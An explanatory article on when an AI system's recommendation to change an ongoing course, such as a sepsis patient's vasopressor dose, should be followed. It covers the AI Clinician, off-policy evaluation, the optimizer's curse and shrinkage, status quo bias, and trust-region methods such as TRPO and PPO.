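# The value of continuity when AI recommends changing an ongoing course of action

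## Changing course: the basic problem and its terms

The value of continuity is the benefit of keeping an ongoing course of action close to its present form when an AI model recommends something else. The choice between them arises whenever an AI system advises on a process that has already started, such as a patient's drug treatment, the running of a machine or a half-finished programming task. The current course is the plan, dose or setting in force when the recommendation arrives. The estimated optimum is the option the model scores highest, which may not be the best one because the score comes from limited data. Someone, such as a doctor or an engineer, or sometimes the system itself, has to decide how far to move towards the estimated optimum.

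People who receive such advice sometimes choose something close to it instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases and laid out the possible treatments on a grid of doses. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8 per cent of decisions and a treatment one step away from it in another 33.2 per cent. Physicians without advice chose a treatment one step away just as often, so the overall rate is little evidence that the advice drew physicians towards it. When the advice was good, physicians who saw it chose a treatment one step away less often than those without advice (21.3 against 48.7 per cent), but when it was poor they did so more often (38.8 against 25.5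 per cent), although the difference for poor advice could be chance.

A recommendation is abrupt when it would change the current course by much more than ordinary adjustments do. The same change in milligrams can be routine for one drug and abrupt for another.

The main example here is sepsis, because researchers have measured the problem in its treatment. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. It plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They adjust both over hours and days, and disagree widely about how much of each to give.

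### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most AI systems that advise on sepsis dosing use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make a sequence of decisions from their consequences. A *state* (s) describes the situation at the moment of decision, such as a patient's vital signs and test results. An *action* (a) is one of the available choices, here a pair of doses. A *reward* (r) is a number that marks how good an outcome is. A *policy* (π) is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. These symbols are standard and also appear in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026).

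The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The *value* of a policy is its expected return. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The estimated optimum in a state is the action with the highest estimated Q.

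*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents a simulated sepsis ward. The only reward is 1 for a patient who survives, and there is no discounting, so the value of a policy is simply the share of simulated patients who live. A policy that imitates the doctors scores 0.78, and the best policy a computer can find scores 0.88. Choosing treatments at random also scores 0.78, because the simulator replaces any rare treatment with an average of the common ones. These figures describe the simulation, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from them.

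### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it by offline reinforcement learning, so it learned only from past records, without trying treatments on patients. The records covered 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital.

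The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps. They described each step by 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. A clustering algorithm grouped similar descriptions into 750 states. An action combines the total fluid given over four hours with the highest vasopressor dose in that period. Each treatment has five levels, one for none and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors gave, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward comes only at the end and is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

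Next, the researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out any transition with fewer than five cases. They then used policy iteration, an algorithm that starts from a random policy, computes the value of each action under it, switches every state to its highest-value action, and repeats until no state's action changes. The resulting policy differs a good deal from practice. In a second set of records, from 128 other hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, while the policy recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time.

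Parts of this design limit how finely the system can represent a change of course. With five levels per drug, the smallest change it can recommend is a whole level. And since the record keeps only the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour block, it doesn't distinguish a gradual increase over the block from an immediate one to the same dose. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" but defended it as a first compromise between the amount of data and the ability to follow rapid changes. Most later work still kept it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and found the best and most stable overall results at one and two hours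 when a single fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour was used throughout.

Researchers can't give patients an unproven policy just to learn its value, so they use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates that value from records made under a different policy, here the doctors' own. The usual method in sepsis research, weighted importance sampling, weights each patient's record. For every decision in the record, the researcher divides the probability of the doctor's action under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy, then multiplies the ratios to get the weight. If doctors gave a certain dose to one in five similar patients and the new policy always gives it, the ratio is 5. If the new policy never gives it, the ratio is 0 and the whole record doesn't count toward the estimate. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

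Because the ratios multiply, long records lose their weight quickly. If the doctors' choice matches the new policy at half of all decisions, independently each time, fewer than one in a thousand records of ten decisions will match throughout. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients shrank to an effective sample of a few dozen. The sample is larger when the new policy stays close to what doctors already do, so Gottesman and colleagues expect the method to be most reliable for refining existing practice. The AI Clinician's policy scored 84.5 by such an estimate and the doctors' scored 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Critics soon disputed this gap.

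### Three things to stay close to

Advice to "stay close" is incomplete unless it specifies what the system should stay close to. This could be the last action taken, the previous version of the system's own policy, or the practice of the people in its data.

Suppose a patient is receiving norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, at 0.30 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. In the hospital's records, doctors usually gave patients in the same state about 0.10. Last month's version of the model recommended 0.50 for that state. For these invented figures, the table shows how far three possible new recommendations are from each reference point.

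| New recommendation | Distance from the dose now running | Distance from the previous version's dose | Distance from the doctors' usual dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Every recommendation in the table is close to one reference point and far from the other two. A developer who checks only that the new version resembles the old one would approve 0.48, the dose with the least support in the records, while a researcher who checks only the records would approve 0.12, which cuts the patient's dose by more than half in one step.

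The previous action matters because the patient's body has to adjust to any change from it, but many systems have no rule about it. Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, point out that reinforcement-learning systems use only the patient's current state to recommend a vasopressor dose. A patient can move from one of the AI Clinician's 750 states to another within four hours, and the recommended dose can then jump several levels even though the policy has not changed.

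Closeness to the previous version is a matter of training. Developers improve a policy in many small updates, and a *trust region* limits how far one update may go. They usually measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over all actions. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical, grows as they become more different, and is infinite if P gives any probability to an action that has none under Q. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. If an old policy chose between two doses with equal probability and a new one chooses the first 80 per cent of the time, the divergence of new from old is 0.19 and that of old from new is 0.22. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out a typical rule, under which the divergence, averaged over the states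 the old policy visits, must stay below a fixed threshold. *TROLL* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, where the actions are the words or word fragments the model may produce next.

KL divergence treats doses as labels and ignores their size. Suppose a policy gives the lowest of five doses 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. Moving 30 percentage points of probability from the lowest dose to either the second lowest or the highest gives the same divergence from the old policy, 0.45, even though the two changes are very different for the patient.

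Measures of how close a policy is to clinicians' practice can disagree, as a comparison of two sepsis policies in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) shows. By KL divergence, the first policy was slightly closer to the clinicians than the second (0.0052 against 0.0057), but it chose the clinicians' own action less often (64.2 per cent of the time against 68.7) and its vasopressor doses deviated more from theirs.

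The third reference point, the practice in the data, is called the *behaviour policy*. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it as the distribution of actions in each state as the dataset records it. If many people with different habits produced the records, the behaviour policy may be an average that no single doctor follows. Closeness to it matters because the records are the only evidence of what an action does. The AI Clinician's designers restricted it to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often. Komorowski and colleagues reported in their reply that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5 per cent or less in the other 237. Even the 5 per cent threshold is loose, since an action that 6 per cent of patients received counts as familiar.

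A policy that starts as a copy of the behaviour policy and changes only in small updates may not stay near the data. In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) prove that a KL penalty towards the previous policy keeps the new one within actions that the data contain, if the set of states and actions is finite and the calculation is exact. With neural networks the updates are only approximate, and they often had trouble with training, which they attribute to small errors that build up from one round to the next. To address this, they added a second KL penalty, towards the behaviour policy.

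### A toy calculation

How far to move depends on what a move costs, and a small invented example separates two kinds of cost. Let d be the share of the distance from the current course to the estimated optimum, so that d = 0 means staying and d = 1 means moving all the way. Suppose the model estimates the gain from a move at

6d − 3d²

This is largest at d = 1, where it equals 3. The curve flattens near the top, so the half move yields 2.25, three quarters of the full gain.

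The estimate may be wrong, and the error may be larger the further the option is from familiar ground. Suppose a cautious decision-maker subtracts 3d² to allow for error. The net gain becomes 6d − 6d², which peaks at 1.5 when d = 0.5 and falls to 0 for the full move (d = 1).

A *switching cost* is a fixed loss that comes from making any change, however small and whatever the merits of the new option. Changing a treatment, for example, takes staff time and can introduce mistakes, and changing a plan can waste finished work. Suppose the switching cost is 2 per change and there is no allowance for error. The full move is still worthwhile, with a net gain of 1, and the half move is barely worthwhile, with a net gain of 0.25. Reaching the optimum in two half moves would gain 3 in total but incur switching costs of 4, for a net loss of 1.

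| Move | Estimated gain | Less error allowance | Less fixed cost | Less both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half (d = 0.5) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Full (d = 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

With both costs present, every move loses and staying is best, though either cost alone would have left some move worth making.

The results depend on the assumed form of the error allowance. Wanjari argues for including an allowance because, if the true value of actions cannot change arbitrarily fast from one action to the next, the error of an estimate that fits the data has a bound that grows with the distance to the nearest data. That bound is proportional to the distance, not to its square. With an allowance of 3d, the half move is still best but its net gain falls to 0.75, and with 6d or more no move is worthwhile even without a fixed cost. Under the squared allowance, some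 small move always yields a net gain before any fixed cost, because the allowance shrinks faster than the gain as d approaches 0.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the records are densest around what the patient is receiving now. Otherwise Wanjari's distance, which is measured from the data, does not agree with d, which is measured from the current course. The premise is false for the patient on 0.30 in the earlier example. Moving down towards 0.10 takes that patient into a range the records cover better, so the allowance for error should shrink along the way.

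In this calculation, if the allowance is kd², the best single move is d = 3/(3 + k), and its gain before any fixed cost is 9/(3 + k). More doubt (a larger k) shortens the best move. The fixed cost does not change the best size of a single move, but it determines whether the move is worth making and favours moving less often. With a fixed cost of 2, moving is worthwhile only when k is below 1.5, and the best move then covers more than two thirds of the distance.

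## Why the estimated best option tends to be overrated

The toy calculation allowed for errors in either direction, but the error in the highest score tends to be upward. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone scores several options imperfectly and picks the highest, its score tends to exceed its true value, even if each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high. An option can come first because it is good or because its score is too high by chance, so picking the top score favors both good options and overestimated ones.

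### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a model scores 25 treatments, the number of actions available to the AI Clinician, and all 25 are equally good. Each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will be about 1.97σ above the true value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for this excess as σ·m, where m is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m is 0.56 for two options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, so the overrating grows slowly with the number of options.

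If σ is 5 percentage points of survival, the winner appears to save almost 10 more patients in every 100 than it really does. The current course is one of the 25, and the error in its estimate averages zero, so switching to the winner appears to raise survival by almost 10 points even though it would make no difference.

Auctions have a version of the same problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the predicted profit. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate, but a model that reports its highest score makes no such adjustment.

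Real differences between the options reduce the overrating, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In 2007 they corrected their results for an example with three options and noise of standard deviation 1. When the true values are 1 apart, the top-scoring option is overrated by 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 originally reported, and the best option scores highest 73 per cent of the time. When the true values are 2 apart, the average overrating falls to 0.21 and the best option scores highest 92 per cent of the time.

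*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an overestimate of what a decision will yield, and that the decision itself may be the best one available. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest score is still the best bet. But someone deciding whether to leave a current course also needs to know whether the gain exceeds the switching cost, and an inflated estimate can make a change look worthwhile when it is not. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws a similar distinction for experiments, in which finding the best treatment limits regret, but deciding whether to deploy it also requires an accurate estimate of its effect.

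When some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking can also be wrong. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. Half the projects had estimation errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives. The other half were no better on average, but their errors had a standard deviation of 200. A noisy project had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time. When the evaluator used the estimates to choose between the top noisy project and the top well-measured one, the choice was wrong about 70 per cent of the time. An evaluator who ignored the noisy projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

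### How the error enters Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, has the same selection step inside its training. After an action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. If the estimates for s′ contain errors, the maximum tends to pick a lucky one. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the inflated target raises Q(s, a), which then raises the estimates for the states that lead to s. The AI Clinician's algorithm, policy iteration, also gives every state its highest-valued action, so it is open to the same error.

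*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves a minimum for the overestimate. Suppose m actions have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates average zero and have a mean square of C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With 25 actions and C = 1, the minimum is 0.20, which occurs when 24 estimates are slightly too high and one is far too low. Typical errors produce a larger overestimate. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, the average overestimate is (m − 1)/(m + 1), or 0.92 for 25 actions. That is 1.6 standard deviations, less than the 1.97 for normal errors because uniform errors have no extreme values.

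A simplified calculation shows how the error can build up over a course of treatment. Suppose the maximum adds an error e in every state. The AI Clinician's 72 hours contain 18 four-hour steps, so the value of an action at the first step depends on 17 later maxima. Its total error is e(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁷), or about 15.5e if γ is 0.99. Actions that lead to poorly recorded states are inflated more, because the estimates there are noisier. This can change the order of the actions, whereas equal inflation would not.

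Double Q-learning reduces the problem by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to score it, so an overestimate in the first set does not automatically raise the score. But *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that approximation errors can leave the method with several possible solutions to settle on, some of which are not optimal.

### Actions without records

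Neural networks assign a value to every action, including actions that never occur in the records. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting unrealistic values *extrapolation error*. They warned that these values may be arbitrarily wrong when there isn't enough similar data. The errors can go in either direction, but choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates, and training then spreads them to earlier states.

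The experiments used a simulated hopping robot. One agent controlled the robot, and a second agent with the same algorithm learned only from the first one's records. Even when both trained on identical records at the same time, the second performed much worse in every trial. In another test, the records came from an already trained expert. The learner soon drifted to actions the expert did not take, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

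An agent that can act corrects its overestimate of an unfamiliar action by trying it, seeing the result and lowering the estimate. An agent that learns only from fixed records, as sepsis models do, never gets that correction. Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this problem by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

The AI Clinician avoids the extreme case because it stores its values in a table and leaves out transitions with fewer than five cases, but its estimates are still noisy when cases are few. Suppose 80 per cent of patients survive and a researcher estimates a treatment's value by averaging their outcomes, scored +100 for survival and −100 for death. The standard error is 3.6 points with 500 patients and 36 points with five.

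### Correcting for noise

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a statement of which values were plausible before the model produced its scores. Suppose the prior for an option's gain over the current course is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the model's estimate y has normal noise with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then gives a corrected estimate of

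μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The factor b lies between 0 and 1. The correction moves estimates toward the prior mean, which is why statisticians call it *shrinkage*. A noisy estimate moves most of the way, and a precise one moves much less.

Suppose the prior for every option has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model estimates a gain of 0.8 for a nearby option, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and a gain of 2.5 for a distant option, with a noise standard deviation of 2. For the nearby option, b is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the corrected gain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For the distant option, b is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the corrected gain is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The distant option's estimated gain was about three times as large, but its corrected gain is slightly smaller. Its estimate would have to exceed 3.2 for its corrected gain to be the larger one.

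The corrected means are close, and if the errors are independent, there is still a 44 per cent chance that the distant option is better than the nearby one. The options differ more in their risk of being worse than the current course, which is about 8 per cent for the nearby option and 29 per cent for the distant one.

If the prior is right, the estimate needs no further correction for having picked the winner. Researchers at Meta confirmed this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) by simulating 10,000 experiments and keeping those with statistically significant gains. The raw estimates were too high on average, but the shrunken ones were not. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection.

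One can estimate a prior from a collection of similar trials. *SAGE* (2026), which presents an AI system that improves prompts by testing variants, does this for its own results. Its measured gains added up to 29.4 per cent, which the paper treats as too high because the system had kept the variants with the best measurements. The noise was larger than the estimated spread of true effects, so the correction moves a typical result more than halfway to the average.

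A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, objected that the assumptions can determine in advance who does best. An analyst who follows the numbers will do best if the options hardly differ before the analysis, but an executive who follows common sense will do best if they differ a lot and the analysis is uninformative. The result in the dosing example also depends on its assumptions.

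| Assumptions | Nearby option | Distant option |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Distant option's noise is 1.5 instead of 2 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Prior standard deviation is 1.5 for both | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Prior standard deviation is 2 for the distant option only | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| The same, with a prior mean of −1.5 for the distant option | 0.64 | 0.50 |

### Does noise grow with distance?

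The example assumes that the distant option has noisier evidence. That assumption is wrong for patients like the one on 0.30 micrograms of norepinephrine, whose current dose is far from most doses in the records.

Neighbouring doses draw on similar patients, so their estimates often share the same errors. titotal notes that correlated errors weaken the optimizer's curse, and a correction that ignores the correlation will shrink the estimates too much. With systematic bias, the correction shrinks them too little. If the records consistently make high doses look better than they are, the top-ranked dose ranks first partly because of that bias, which a formula for random noise will not remove.

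Where distant options have noisier estimates, their true effects may also vary more. A large change of dose, for example, can usually do much more good or harm than a small one. As titotal points out, shrinkage depends on the ratio of noise to true spread. If both are four times larger for the distant option, its estimate shrinks by the same proportion as the nearby option's. This is a serious objection to using one prior for all options. In the table, doubling the distant option's prior spread puts it well ahead, and only a negative prior mean puts it behind again. The argument for the nearby option then depends on believing that large departures from the current course do harm on average.

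### When the current course deserves trust

That belief is reasonable if experience has shaped the current course. A doctor who has spent several hours adjusting a vasopressor dose in response to blood pressure readings has seen how this patient responds, and some of that information may be missing from the model's 48 variables. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, give a related reason for keeping an earlier choice: when analysis takes a lot of effort, a person may sensibly analyse a decision once and then assume the choice was well founded unless circumstances change much.

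Experience can mislead too. If a doctor tries several doses and keeps the one that preceded the best reading, that reading may have been partly luck. Later readings under the same dose are a fairer test, so a dose that has kept working deserves more confidence than one the doctor has just chosen.

Other current courses were chosen with little thought. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a 1986 survey of people in a US pension scheme for teachers, who had to divide their contributions between a stock fund and a fund of bonds, loans and property. Only one in three considered their initial division an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. Almost half of all participants had split the money equally. An arbitrary choice like this gives no reason to expect harm from changing it.

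### Status quo bias

People tend to favour the current course whether or not they have good reason to. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some saw the options presented neutrally, and others saw one described as the existing arrangement. Across the questions, an option chosen by a share n of students under neutral wording was chosen by about 0.17 + 0.83n when it was the status quo and about 0.83n when it was an alternative. Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59 to 41 in favour of the existing one. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with two preregistered experiments, found strong support for the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

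In another question, which resembles choosing a dose, the students had to decide how much water to allocate to a town during a drought. They were told what a previous commissioner had allocated in an earlier drought. They chose an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000 and 200,000 when it was 300,000, although the information about the town's needs was the same. The earlier figure shifted the average answer towards it, but the two did not match.

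Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied the health insurance of Harvard employees. Among people who first enrolled in 1986, 9.8 per cent chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 31.0 per cent of everyone else, and the gap persisted within age groups. Yet when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version with higher deductibles, 466 of its members switched to it within a year. They were more willing to make a small change than to join an unfamiliar plan. Some of this behaviour may be sensible, because both Blue Cross plans let members choose their own doctors. The questionnaire is better evidence of bias, because most of its questions ruled out switching costs.

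### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If so, the person has to explain why the present value is better than those on either side. Most possible values are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Someone who can't explain why it is one is probably favouring the status quo. A doctor who refuses to raise norepinephrine from 0.30 to 0.35 should be able to say whether 0.25 would be better and, if not, why 0.30 is right.

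One possible answer is that the present value evolved. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because natural selection would have removed worse ratios. They say the argument holds only if the environment and the trade-offs are much the same as before, trial and error has had time to find the optimum, and the process selected for what we now want. The same conditions apply to doses. A doctor may have adjusted the dose carefully, but for the patient's condition six hours ago, or to reach a target blood pressure only loosely related to survival.

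Another answer is that change brings expense and disruption, so the United States might be right not to convert to metric units even if it would do better with them. Bostrom and Ord reply that these burdens occur once while the benefits last. That argument is weaker for a dose the doctor will revise again in four hours. Bostrom and Ord also offer a *double reversal test*. Suppose a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe, permanent treatment would exactly offset the loss. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. They argue that if it would be wrong to push intelligence back down, raising it would probably have been good from the start.

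The double test accounts for the burden of adjusting to a new level, since that arises whether the level rises or falls. It does not fully account for the burden of the intervention itself, which Bostrom and Ord assume is small. A person might leave the higher level alone only because lowering it would be burdensome, which doesn't show that raising it was worthwhile. This gap matters for treatments in which every change carries a risk.

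A defender of the current course can also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord reply that change can bring unexpected gains too, so uncertainty favours staying only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. The shrinkage formula is consistent with this, because with a prior mean of 0 it reduces a positive estimate but never makes it negative. Noise alone can therefore justify preferring a nearby option to a distant one, but not rejecting both to stay on the current course. Rejecting both is justified only by a switching cost, a prior that favours the current course, or a special aversion to harm.

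Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. A doctor who rejects both 0.25 and 0.35 therefore has more to explain than one who rejects both zero and 0.60.

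## Trust regions: limiting how far a policy moves in training

Each time developers update a policy in training, they choose between a small change and a large one. Data from the current policy suggest that some actions would be better, and the update can make those actions slightly more likely or adopt them everywhere at once. Theorems give limits on how large an update can safely be, and experiments show what happens when updates exceed those limits.

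### Conservative policy iteration

Policy iteration, the algorithm behind the AI Clinician, makes the largest move possible because it switches every state to its highest-valued action. The resulting *greedy* policy is at least as good as the old one if the values are exact, but it can be much worse if they are wrong. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, cite a guarantee that limits the loss to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the values, or 198 times that error when γ = 0.99.

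Their alternative, *conservative policy iteration*, mixes the two policies:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) · π_old(a|s) + α · π_greedy(a|s)

With α = 0.1, the new policy follows the greedy policy in one decision out of ten, on average, and the old policy otherwise. If the old policy gives 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine and the greedy policy gives 0.50, the new policy gives 0.50 one time in ten and 0.10 the rest of the time, never the weighted average of 0.14. A conservative update therefore makes large dose changes rare but no smaller.

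Developers keep α small because their data come from the old policy. The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a), is the gain from taking that action once and then returning to the old policy. It equals Q(s, a) minus the value of the state, and developers can estimate it from these data. The *policy advantage*, 𝔸, is the greedy policy's advantage averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The true gain, however, depends on the states that the new policy visits, which match the old policy's only until the new policy first does something different.

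Suppose doctors sometimes raise a vasopressor dose sharply for one four-hour step and then lower it again, and their patients do well. The sharp rise then has a positive advantage in the records. Under a new policy that keeps the dose high at every step, patients will reach twelve hours at a high dose. This rarely happened under the old policy, so such patients hardly count in the average, and the estimate barely reflects how they would fare.

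A small α makes such cases uncommon. Over the AI Clinician's 18 steps, the chance that a patient reaches the last decision without any earlier action from the greedy policy is (1 − α)¹⁷. That is 84 per cent for α = 0.01 and 17 per cent for α = 0.1. Kakade and Langford turn this reasoning into a lower limit on the improvement:

gain ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the greedy policy's average advantage. The formula uses values multiplied by 1 − γ, so they lie between 0 and the largest possible reward, R. For small α, the benefit grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so if 𝔸 is positive, a small enough step always helps.

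Choosing α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the greedy policy in one of every 4,000 decisions. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A series of such steps can still end at a poor policy. The algorithm stops when it can't find a policy with a clearly positive advantage, but that advantage is an average over the states that training visits. If the best policy would visit some state 50 times as often as training does, the upper limit on how far the final policy falls short of the best one is 50 times as large as it would be with a perfect match. Kakade and Langford therefore start their training runs from a wide range of states, which is possible in a simulator but not with hospital records. Neural networks raise a further problem because they only approximate values. *Monotone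 and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that *conservative policy iteration* had no version for approximate values that kept the guarantee at every step.

### The TRPO bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, found mixtures unwieldy and extended the guarantee to any two policies. Their method, TRPO, replaces α with a distance between the policies. Let η be a policy's true expected return. Let L be the *surrogate*, the return that the old data predict for the new policy on the assumption that it visits the same states as the old one. Then

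η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(π_old ‖ π_new), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The maximum is over all states, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the two policies choose differently. Its error comes from cases where they differ at least twice, and the chance of this grows with the square of the chance that they differ at one decision. KL divergence also grows with the square of a small shift in probabilities, so it can serve as the penalty.

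With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the constant C is 39,600, so a surrogate gain of 0.1 guarantees improvement only if the KL divergence stays below about 0.0000025 in every state. The last column of the table shows what the limit means for a policy that has been choosing each of two doses half the time.

| Discount factor γ | C | KL limit for a surrogate gain of 0.1 | Largest shift from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
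| 0.9 | 360 | 0.00028 | 50 to 51.2 per cent |
| 0.99 | 39,600 | 0.0000025 | 50 to 50.11 per cent |
| 0.999 | 3,996,000 | 0.000000025 | 50 to 50.01 per cent |

C rises so steeply because an early deviation affects more of the later states that count towards the return when there is less discounting. Developers of language models usually can't tell whether an answer is correct until it is complete, so they don't discount later words, which sets γ to 1, its maximum. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, prove that the TRPO trust region then contains only the old policy, so the guarantee permits no change.

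An update outside the limit is not guaranteed to improve the policy, but it may still do so, because the bound assumes the worst consequences that any disagreement could have. In their experiments, Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed KL limit of 0.01, about 4,000 times looser than the limit in the example with γ = 0.99. This would let an even split between two doses move to 57 per cent for one of them in a single update. The method learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A method with a fixed penalty coefficient in place of the KL limit did well on the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards. These results support the looser limit for simulated robots, where a fall does no harm.

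Schulman and colleagues also relaxed the limit by applying it to the average KL divergence over visited states, because enforcing it in every state was impractical. On a simple balancing task where they could compare the two, the stricter version learned somewhat more slowly and ended with similar results. But an average allows large changes in rare states. If a state accounts for 1 per cent of visits and nothing else changes, the KL divergence there can reach 1, enough to raise the probability of one of two equally likely actions to 96 per cent. One permitted update could therefore almost entirely change the treatment given to an uncommon kind of patient. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that the average limit still gives a worst-case bound on the loss in return, but that return is averaged over all patients, so the bound offers little protection to a small group.

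### PPO and clipping

TRPO has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at each update, which is slow for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO, that removes the incentive to move too far. For each action in the data, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

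min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A]

where A is the estimated advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. A common choice is c = 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave a certain dose 10 per cent of the time and patients did better than expected. The objective improves as the probability of that dose rises to 12 per cent, then stays flat. If patients did worse than expected, the objective improves as the probability falls to 8 per cent, then stays flat. Because the formula takes a minimum, this limit does not apply when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, so the full incentive to correct it remains.

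Schulman and colleagues compared these limits on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without any limit averaged −0.39, mostly because one robot did far worse than a random policy. Every limit did far better. Clipping scored between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on c, and KL penalties scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The ranking of the limits is less certain, because the researchers tried several settings of each. The 0.82 is the best setting's score, so it is subject to the upward bias that Smith and Winkler described.

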